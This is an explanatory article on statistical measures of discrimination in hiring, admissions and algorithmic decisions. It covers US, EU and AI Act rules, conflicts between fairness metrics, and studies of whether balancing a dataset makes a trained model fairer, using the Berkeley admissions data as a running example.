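A US employer can no longer rely on a federal agency's 80% threshold as a safe harbour, and the threshold never gave much protection. A significance test on each separate practice, with an estimate of the gap's size, is now the better starting point for step 1. If courts adopt the Office of Legal Counsel's view, an overall gap will be even weaker evidence, and plaintiffs will need to show gaps that remain after accounting for the factors an employer is likely to raise.

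The data may also become harder to get. On 8 December the EEOC voted to stop collecting the yearly reports that large companies had filed since 1966 on their workers' race, ethnicity and sex in each job category (NPR, *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race*, 2026). The reports seldom proved discrimination, but investigators used them, like the four-fifths rule, to decide where to look. The EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, argues that companies misused the figures to favour some groups in hiring, and that the agency can still subpoena data. Kalpana Kotagal, who voted against the change, replied that getting rid of the data won't end discrimination.

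### States and New York City

State laws preserve parts of the older approach. California's employment regulations have long incorporated the 1978 guidelines by name, so the federal vote alone does not remove them there. New Jersey adopted detailed rules on disparate impact in December 2025. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in hiring in ways that have a discriminatory effect, even if they don't intend to discriminate.

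California also collects its own data from private employers with at least 100 workers, one or more of them in the state. They must report pay bands and hours worked by job category, race, ethnicity and sex, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *EEOC Votes to Scrap 60-Year-Old Workforce Demographic Reporting Requirements*. These reports are more useful than the federal ones because they include hours worked, which an analyst can treat as a legitimate factor in pay. Since 2026, employers have had to store the demographic data separately from personnel records, so anyone measuring a pay gap has to join the two first.

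New York City's Local Law 144 is unusual in naming a measure. The city began enforcing it in July 2023. An employer that uses software to substantially assist or replace human judgement in hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor examine the tool every year, and must publish a summary. The auditor has to calculate impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two crossed. There are two formulas:

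- If the tool selects people, the impact ratio is the group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group.
- If the tool gives scores, the auditor first finds each group's scoring rate, the share of its members who score above the median of everyone in the sample. The impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest group's rate.

A ratio based on the share of each group scoring above the median can miss a gap among the people the employer selects. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women take a scored test, and 500 of each score above the median. The published ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the top 100 scorers and 80 of them are men, 8% of the men and 2% of the women get an interview, a ratio of 0.25. An auditor who wants to know how the tool affects applicants should also report the ratio at the cutoff score the employer uses.

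The rules let an auditor leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as long as the summary gives the group's size and rate. This avoids extreme ratios that come from only a few people, as COMPAS's 100% did. The law sets no minimum ratio, so a tool with Berkeley's ratio of 0.68 would comply once the employer had published the figure. A rejected applicant could still use the figure as evidence in a Title VII claim.

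### "Particular disadvantage" in the European Union

Several EU directives define indirect discrimination in nearly the same words. It occurs when an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice would put people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage compared with others, unless a legitimate aim justifies it and the means are appropriate and necessary. The claimant has to establish facts from which a court can presume discrimination, and the burden of proof then moves to the other side.

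The definition sets no numerical threshold, and the word "would" means that a claimant may not need statistics at all. In O'Flynn (1996), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that it was enough for a rule to be liable to affect migrant workers more than others. In CHEZ (2015), an electricity company had put its meters six or seven metres up on poles in a mostly Roma district of a Bulgarian town, but within easy reach elsewhere. The Court said that "particular disadvantage" means that a practice disadvantages people of one ethnic origin in particular, and that the disadvantage need not be serious or especially significant.

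Where a case depends on numbers, the leading judgment is Seymour-Smith (1999). British workers could claim for unfair dismissal only after two years in a job. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met this condition, an impact ratio of 0.89, which would have passed the four-fifths screen. The Court said a disparity could be shown if the share of women who qualified was considerably smaller than the share of men, or if the gap was smaller but persisted over a long period. It doubted that the 1985 figures were enough on their own. The UK's highest court then looked at seven years of data, found the gap persistent enough to show a disparity, and accepted the government's justification for the rule.

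Wachter and colleagues argue that the absence of a threshold is deliberate. Judges have had to assess part-time work, pensions, pay and electricity meters, and what counts as a considerable gap depends on the harm, the people compared and the region. A company therefore cannot know in advance whether its gap is too large, and courts have sometimes relied on common sense even where data existed. This unpredictability makes it hard to build software that certifies a dataset as lawful.

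Wachter and colleagues base their case for conditional demographic disparity on Seymour-Smith. The Court said the best method was to compare, in both groups, the people who could satisfy the condition with those who could not. Wachter and colleagues call this a "gold standard", but say courts often look at only half of it, such as the people a rule excludes. Demographic disparity uses both halves. If the British workforce had contained equal numbers of men and women, women would have been 57.9% of those who failed the two-year condition and 47.1% of those who met it, a disparity of 10.8 points.

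The conditional part is more debatable because it adjusts for legitimate factors before the court has considered any justification. If claimants had to condition on department, the Berkeley gap would disappear at the first stage, and the university would never have to explain why it gave so few places to the departments that women chose. If claimants also present the unconditional figure, the court can decide whether that allocation was justified, with the burden of proof on the university.

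An average pay gap that would otherwise be weak evidence of discrimination can be strong evidence when workers cannot tell how their pay is set. In Danfoss (1989), men at a Danish company earned about 7% more than women on average, and no worker could tell how the company had set their pay. The Court ruled that the company had to prove its pay system was not discriminatory.

EU law now has one numerical trigger, in the Pay Transparency Directive, which member states had to implement by June 2026. Larger employers must carry out a pay assessment with workers' representatives if men's and women's average pay differs by 5% or more within a category of workers who do the same work or work of equal value, and the employer neither justifies the gap nor fixes it within six months. Like the four-fifths rule, the 5% threshold prompts a closer look, but it applies to a conditional measure, in which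 the category of work is the only built-in legitimate factor.

The Court has been less willing to recognise discrimination based on a combination of attributes. In Parris (2016), an Irish lecturer's same-sex partner could not receive a survivor's pension because the couple had not formalised their relationship before the lecturer turned 60, which Irish law had not allowed them to do. The Court found no discrimination by age or by sexual orientation alone, and held that combining the two did not create a new category of discrimination. A claimant in that position would lose despite a high crossed score, because the separate score would be zero.

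### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 goes further than discrimination law by requiring providers of high-risk AI systems to examine datasets before anyone complains. Article 10 applies to the data used to train, validate and test these systems, which include those for hiring, credit scoring and university admissions. Article 10(2)(f) requires providers to examine the data for biases likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. Article 10(2)(g) requires suitable measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases.

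Neither point names a measure or a threshold, and neither do the directives that define the prohibited discrimination they refer to. A provider that trained an admissions model on the Berkeley table could comply in good faith by measuring the overall gap of 14.2 points, the −3.6-point gap or both, provided it could defend the choice. Including the overall gap would be safer, since "particular disadvantage" covers the whole effect of a neutral practice on a group, and the law considers justification at a later step.

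Measuring discrimination requires data on the protected attribute. EU data protection law lets organisations record sex and age fairly freely, but it generally forbids them to process "special categories" such as ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. A 2026 regulation amending the AI Act adds Article 4a, which allows an exception for finding and correcting bias. The original Act gave a similar exception only to providers of high-risk systems. Article 4a also covers other systems and the organisations that use them. The exception applies only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be inadequate for the purpose. The organisation must also limit and document access to the sensitive data and delete it once the bias has been corrected.

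The same regulation postpones the high-risk duties, including Article 10, until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and admissions, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are meant to fill in the technical detail. Their draft standard on bias, prEN 18283, covers concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems. A provider that follows a finished standard can presume that it complies with the matching parts of the Act, but only after the European Commission publishes the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal. Until then, providers have to pick their own measures. The Act requires their technical documentation to state which metrics they used to measure potentially discriminatory impacts.

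## When measures conflict, and what a balanced dataset does for a model

Providers who have to state which measures they used usually can't report a good score on all of them, because some measures conflict whenever the groups differ. A good score on a dataset also doesn't guarantee a good score for a model trained on it.

### Equal rates overall or in each department

The statistical parity difference is the sum of the explained and the unexplained difference. Statistical parity requires this sum to be zero, while conditional statistical parity requires only the unexplained difference to be zero. A university therefore can't satisfy both if legitimate factors explain part of the difference.

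Suppose the six Berkeley departments had admitted 260 more women, enough to match the men's overall rate, and had picked them at random from the women they rejected. Women would then have led in every department, and by more than 10 points:

| Department | Women's lead in 1973 | Women's lead with 260 more admitted |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20.3 points | 23.9 points |
| B | 5.0 | 11.5 |
| C | −2.9 | 10.6 |
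| D | 1.8 | 15.1 |
| E | −3.8 | 11.6 |
| F | 1.1 | 20.1 |

Equal admission rates within departments would have widened the overall gap. If each department had kept its number of places and admitted men and women at the same rate, 45.1% of the men and 29.5% of the women would have got in, a gap of 15.6 points instead of 14.2.

The explained part disappears if men and women apply to the departments in the same proportions, if all departments are equally selective, or if the differences happen to cancel out. The university controlled the number of places, and if it had moved them until every department admitted 38.8% of its applicants, Department A would have admitted 362 people instead of 601, and Department F 277 instead of 46. Both conditions could then have held. An analyst who thinks the existing allocation of places was justified will keep the conditional measure and accept the overall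 gap.

### Equal selection rates or equal error rates

Statistical parity also conflicts with equalised odds, which applies to a model's predictions. Let TPR be the share of people with a favourable recorded outcome whom the model selects, and FPR the share of people with an unfavourable one whom it selects. For any group,

selection rate = base rate × TPR + (1 − base rate) × FPR

Under equalised odds, TPR and FPR are the same in both groups. Subtracting one group's equation from the other's leaves

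gap in selection rates = (p_a − p_d) × (TPR − FPR)

as del Barrio, Gordaliza and Loubes (2020) show in *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning*. The gap is zero only if the groups have equal base rates or if TPR equals FPR. In the latter case the model selects people with good outcomes no more often than people with bad ones, so it is no better than chance. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) credits an earlier version of this result to Barocas and colleagues.

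A model of the Berkeley decisions with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 20% for both men and women would select men 8.5 percentage points more often than women (14.2 × 0.6). A perfect model would reproduce the full 14.2-point gap. The conflict hardly matters when base rates are close, because the selection gap can't exceed the gap in base rates.

*Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) illustrates the conflict with a hypothetical bank. The bank has too many mortgage applications to investigate them all, so a model preselects the applicants who seem likely to repay on time. In the test data, 2,000 of 6,000 experienced workers and 200 of 2,000 young workers repaid on time, so the base rates are 33% and 10%. The table compares four possible models, with the figure for experienced workers first in each cell.

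| Model | Repayers selected (TPR) | Non-repayers selected (FPR) | All applicants selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30%, 30% | 30%, 30% | 30%, 30% |
| B | 70%, 70% | 30%, 30% | 43%, 34% |
| C | 70%, 70% | 10%, 26% | 30%, 30% |
| D | 45%, 80% | 30%, 30% | 35%, 35% |

Model A satisfies both conditions, but the bank could do as well by drawing lots. Model B satisfies equalised odds and selects experienced workers 9 percentage points more often than young workers. Models C and D select both groups equally often, but their errors differ between the groups. In Model C, 78% of the experienced workers selected would repay but only 23% of the young workers selected would, so a careful investigation would then reject most of the young ones. Model D misses 55% of the experienced workers who would repay and 20% of the young ones.

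Bargh and colleagues also explain the conflict geometrically. If both groups have the selection rate q, the possible pairs of error rates for a group with base rate p lie on a straight line:

TPR = (1 − 1/p) × FPR + q/p

The slope is −2 for a base rate of a third and −9 for a base rate of 10%. Because the slopes differ, the lines cross only once, where TPR and FPR both equal q. A lottery that selects people with probability q gives the same rates.

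Statistical parity is also hard to combine with predictive parity, which requires selected people to succeed at the same rate in each group. A yes-or-no model can satisfy both, but del Barrio and colleagues show that the groups' true positive rates must then be inversely proportional to their base rates. For the bank, even if such a model found every young worker who would repay, it would find only 30% of the experienced workers who would.

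### Advice to lawmakers

Bargh and colleagues, at the research centre of the Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security, give advice on rules that rely on statistical parity alone. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights has a framework for organisations that use profiling to choose people for closer investigation. It tests whether each group's share of the people selected matches its share of the population, which the paper proves is the same as statistical parity. Model B would fail this test because young workers are 25% of applicants but 21% of those selected, while Model C would pass. The framework does not explicitly mention error rates.

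They make four main recommendations:

- Compare the groups' base rates before enforcing statistical parity or relying on it.
- Check base rates among the people to whom an organisation applies the model, as well as in the data used to train and test it.
- Where only equal error rates matter, as they might in court judgments, treat a failed statistical parity test with caution.
- Where the law needs both conditions and base rates differ, either select at random or deal with the social causes of the difference.

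The advice to check base rates is sound for the bank if it knows who repaid. It is harder to follow in the investigations that the Dutch framework covers, because an agency usually learns who broke the rules only by investigating them. As with arrest records, investigating one group more often can raise its recorded base rate, and the gap between groups would then seem to justify the extra investigations that produced it. An agency could instead estimate base rates by investigating a random sample of people.

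### Which condition gives way

Which condition to relax depends mainly on whether the recorded outcome can be trusted. Whether a borrower repaid is close to a fact, so equalised odds compares the predictions with something real, and statistical parity should be relaxed. When the outcome is a committee's judgement about whom to admit, equal error rates mean only that the model copies the committee equally well for both groups, so equalised odds should be relaxed instead. Bargh and colleagues similarly consider it realistic to trust repayment records but say that it may be unrealistic to trust past hiring decisions.

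Del Barrio and colleagues instead recommend statistical parity when the protected attribute has distorted people's recorded characteristics, and equalised odds when it has distorted the decision, provided the truth about past decisions is available. That qualification seems essential, since a model that copies distorted decisions satisfies equalised odds when tested against those decisions.

Arrest records are partly fact and partly judgement, so it is better to report both measures for them. Even a reliable record can reflect unjust circumstances, and some people think a decision should not pass these on. A bank that holds this view can keep statistical parity and choose between Models C and D, knowing which errors it accepts. For a model trained on the Berkeley decisions, the sensible tests are statistical parity and its conditional form.

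### Does a balanced dataset produce a fairer model?

Many people balance a dataset hoping that a model trained on it will be fair. Duong and Conrad tested this with FairDo, a program that deletes rows from a dataset to lower its discrimination score. They split the Adult, Bank Marketing and COMPAS datasets into 80% for training and 20% for testing, and changed only the training part. A genetic algorithm searched for the rows to keep. It started with 200 candidate selections, then combined and altered the best ones for 400 generations. Duong and Conrad repeated each run ten times.

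| Dataset | Score | Before | After | Subgroups left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Separate | 20% | 13% | 10 of 10 |
| Adult | Crossed | 31% | 16% | 10 of 10 |
| Bank Marketing | Separate | 24% | 5% | 48 of 48 |
| Bank Marketing | Crossed | 33% | 15% | 46.2 of 48 |
| COMPAS | Separate | 30% | 5% | 34 of 34 |
| COMPAS | Crossed | 100% | 17% | 28.8 of 34 |

Duong and Conrad report that discrimination fell by 28% on average, which is the mean of the six falls in percentage points. Half of that average comes from the crossed score for COMPAS, which fell by 83 points while about five subgroups disappeared from the data. The other five falls average 17 points.

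They then trained four kinds of model on the original and the reduced data and tested them on the untouched 20%. The paper gives exact figures only for a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) trained on Bank Marketing. Using the reduced data lowered the crossed score of its predictions from 38% to 15%. Its performance, measured as the chance of ranking a person with a favourable outcome above one without, fell by 2%. Performance fell by 1% to 3% across all the models, and the researchers describe the other drops in discrimination as similar.

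Duong and Conrad got less encouraging results in another 2024 paper, *Trusting Fair Data*. They used the same three datasets and four kinds of model, with a version of FairDo designed to also keep as many rows as possible. The fairness of the predictions showed no clear trend, and in one experiment the predictions became significantly less fair. They conclude that deleting rows guarantees an improvement only in the training data.

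FairPrep is a benchmark for methods that change data before training. *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (Oldfield, Xu and Kandanaarachchi, 2025) compared four such methods. The table gives the statistical parity difference in the data, in percentage points.

| Method | What it changes | Adult | COMPAS | German Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 19.5 | 13.5 | 7.5 |
| Reweighing | The weight of each row | 0 | 0 | 0 |
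| Learned fair representations | Features and outcomes | 4.3 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Disparate impact remover | Features | 19.5 | 13.5 | 7.5 |
| Optimised pre-processing | Features and outcomes | 5.0 | 5.4 | 5.2 |

Reweighing gives each row the weight

W = P(group) × P(outcome) / P(group and outcome)

In the Berkeley data, each admitted woman gets a weight of 1.28, each rejected woman 0.88, each admitted man 0.87 and each rejected man 1.10. Both sexes then have a weighted admission rate of 38.8%, and nobody's record changes.

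Learned fair representations, which rebuild the data so that it reveals less about the protected attribute, got low discrimination scores but greatly changed the recorded outcomes. On German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 loan applicants, the method marked everyone as a good credit risk, including the 300 recorded as bad. On COMPAS, it cut the number of favourable outcomes from 2,795 to 161. Someone who looked only at the gap between groups would think both results were excellent.

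Oldfield and colleagues consider the disparate impact remover insufficient because its scores did not change. The scores could not have changed, because they depend only on groups and outcomes, and the method edits features but not outcomes. A fair test of the method has to measure predictions.

The paper reports one comparison of predictions, from a logistic regression trained on Adult with and without reweighing. With reweighing, most of the fairness measures were closer to their ideal values, and accuracy was about the same. This is encouraging, but it is only one model on one dataset.

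In a much larger comparison, *Bias Begins with Data*, Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) found smaller effects. They trained 5,440 models on 44 datasets, using seven fairness methods and a plain baseline. The methods often changed a model's fairness and accuracy scores by 0.01 or less, and no method was consistently best. Only two of the seven methods change the data, so the result is weak evidence about data methods.

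### Why the score may not carry over

Zhang, Wu and Wu (2017), in *Achieving Non-Discrimination in Prediction*, prove an identity that shows where a new gap can come from:

gap in predictions = gap in data + error bias

A group's net error is the share of its members that the model wrongly selects minus the share it wrongly rejects. The error bias is the advantaged group's net error minus the disadvantaged group's. The gap between the groups' selection rates under the model equals the gap in the data plus the error bias, so removing the gap in the data does not remove the error bias.

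The reweighed Berkeley table shows how large the other term can be. Suppose a model uses only an applicant's department and admits everyone whose estimated chance of admission is above 50%. In the reweighed table, the chance is 61% in Department A, 58% in B and below 40% everywhere else. The model therefore admits everyone who applied to A or B and nobody else. That is 51.5% of the men and 7.2% of the women, a gap of 44 points. The same model trained on the original table would make the same decisions.

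This model admits 520 men whom the committees rejected and rejects 451 women whom they admitted. It also makes some errors in the opposite direction. Adding the error bias of 30 points to the original gap of 14 gives the model's gap of 44.

The model never saw the applicants' sex, but department served as a proxy for it. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) measure the strength of proxies by training a second model to guess the protected attribute from the other columns. They score its guesses by the area under the curve (AUC), where 0.5 means the columns carry no information about that attribute. Guessing sex from department at Berkeley scores 0.77.

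They also added faults to training data and tested the models on clean data. In some runs they removed members of the disadvantaged group, sometimes all of them, and in others they changed the group's favourable outcomes to unfavourable ones. Removing people did less harm than researchers usually assume, while proxies combined with biased outcomes could do far more harm. A low class imbalance is therefore little reassurance that a dataset is safe to train on. Simson and colleagues found that the results of all seven of their methods were influenced by how well the other columns predict the protected attribute.

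A model usually gives each person a score, and somebody chooses the cutoff for a favourable decision. If the cutoff in the Berkeley example dropped from 50% to 37%, the model would also admit everyone who applied to Department C, and the gap would shrink from 44 points to 24. Oldfield and colleagues tried every cutoff from 0.01 to 0.99 on their model of the original Adult data and found that its fairness measures varied a lot. As with scored hiring tests, the gap that matters is the one at the cutoff the organisation will use.

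The recorded outcome can also depend on a cutoff. Adult counts an income above $50,000 as favourable, although the median US income in 1994 was $26,000. Only 11% of women and 12% of Black people earned more than $50,000. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the dataset with exact incomes and moved the cutoff between $6,000 and $70,000. This substantially changed the size of the gaps and how well three methods reduced them. Reaching statistical parity reduced accuracy significantly more with a cutoff near $25,000 than with one near $50,000. Duong and Conrad, and Oldfield and colleagues, used Adult with its original cutoff, so their results for it may not hold for other definitions of a high income.

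A model may judge people from a different population than the one it was trained on. Ding and colleagues trained models on census data from one US state, tested them in another, and found that both accuracy and fairness could improve or worsen. *Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens* (2026) compared models trained on a selected part of a dataset with models trained on an unbiased sample. For all five models, training on the selected part gave a larger gap in selection rates on the Adult dataset (0.23 against 0.16 for TabPFN, a model pre-trained for tables) and a slightly smaller one on Bank Marketing.

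Editing a dataset can itself create a shift. Zhang and colleagues built an artificial population from Adult in which men's rate of high incomes was 13 points above women's, and drew training sets of 2,000 people from it. Changing outcomes cut the gap in the data to 0.1 points, but a decision tree's predictions still had a gap of 6.7 points. Randomly reversing some predictions to reduce the error bias brought that down to 1.6 points.

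Zhang and colleagues then tried a method that changes columns other than the outcome. The gap in the data again fell to 0.1 points, but the gap in the predictions was 9.5 points even after the same adjustment, because the model was trained on altered characteristics and new people have their real ones. More data did not help, as the gap was 10.7 points with 10,000 people. They conclude that a guarantee is possible only for methods that change just the outcomes, and only if someone also checks the model's errors.

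The safest test of a balanced dataset is therefore to train the model on the edited data and measure its predictions on unedited records it has not seen, as Duong and Conrad did. Those records should resemble the people the organisation will judge. If the recorded outcomes are suspect, the analyst can still compare selection rates, which do not depend on those outcomes.

### Improving a score by deleting people

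Deleting records could bring Berkeley's overall gap to zero without changing any admission decision. Deleting 584 of the 1,278 rejected women would leave 1,251 women with an admission rate of 44.5%, the same as the men's. Deleting 547 admitted men would also close the gap.

*Trusting Fair Data* proposes two checks on such edits. The first is coverage, the requirement behind its penalty for missing groups: at least one member of every group must remain. The second is data loss, the share of rows deleted. The program that picks the rows to keep takes both into account by minimising

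α × (score / β) + (1 − α) × data loss

The weight α, set to one half, determines how much the score matters compared with data loss. β sets the scale of the score. It can be the dataset's original score, so that the program measures relative improvement, or roughly 1, the largest possible score. This choice matters a great deal. The ranges below cover two search methods.

| Dataset | Original score | Score and rows kept, β = original score | Score and rows kept, β ≈ 1 |
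|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 17% | 5–8%, 54% | 16–17%, 99% |
| Bank Marketing | 25% | 6–11%, 51–53% | 25%, 99% |
| COMPAS | 21% | 1–3%, 53–54% | 15%, 94–96% |

The program deleted almost half of the data, except on Adult and Bank Marketing, where it achieved almost nothing. Some of this loss probably comes from the search, which has no rule for picking the rows that matter most. In the Berkeley data, which has only two groups, a targeted deletion needs to remove 13% of the rows.

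That targeted deletion would also pass both checks, since many women remain and little data is lost. But it would remove 46% of the rejected women and nobody else. If those women were chosen at random across all departments, women would have a higher admission rate than men in every department of the edited table, by 6 to 28 percentage points. A third check, a count of the deleted rows by group and outcome published with the score, would reveal this.

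Another weakness of coverage is that a single remaining member satisfies it, and one person's admission rate can only be 0% or 100%. A minimum group size would be better, though it would make some datasets impossible to balance by deletion. In those cases reweighing is worth trying first, since it keeps every row. Whichever method the analyst uses, the score of the edited table is evidence only about the training data. To judge whether the original decisions treated the groups differently, the analyst needs the complete records.
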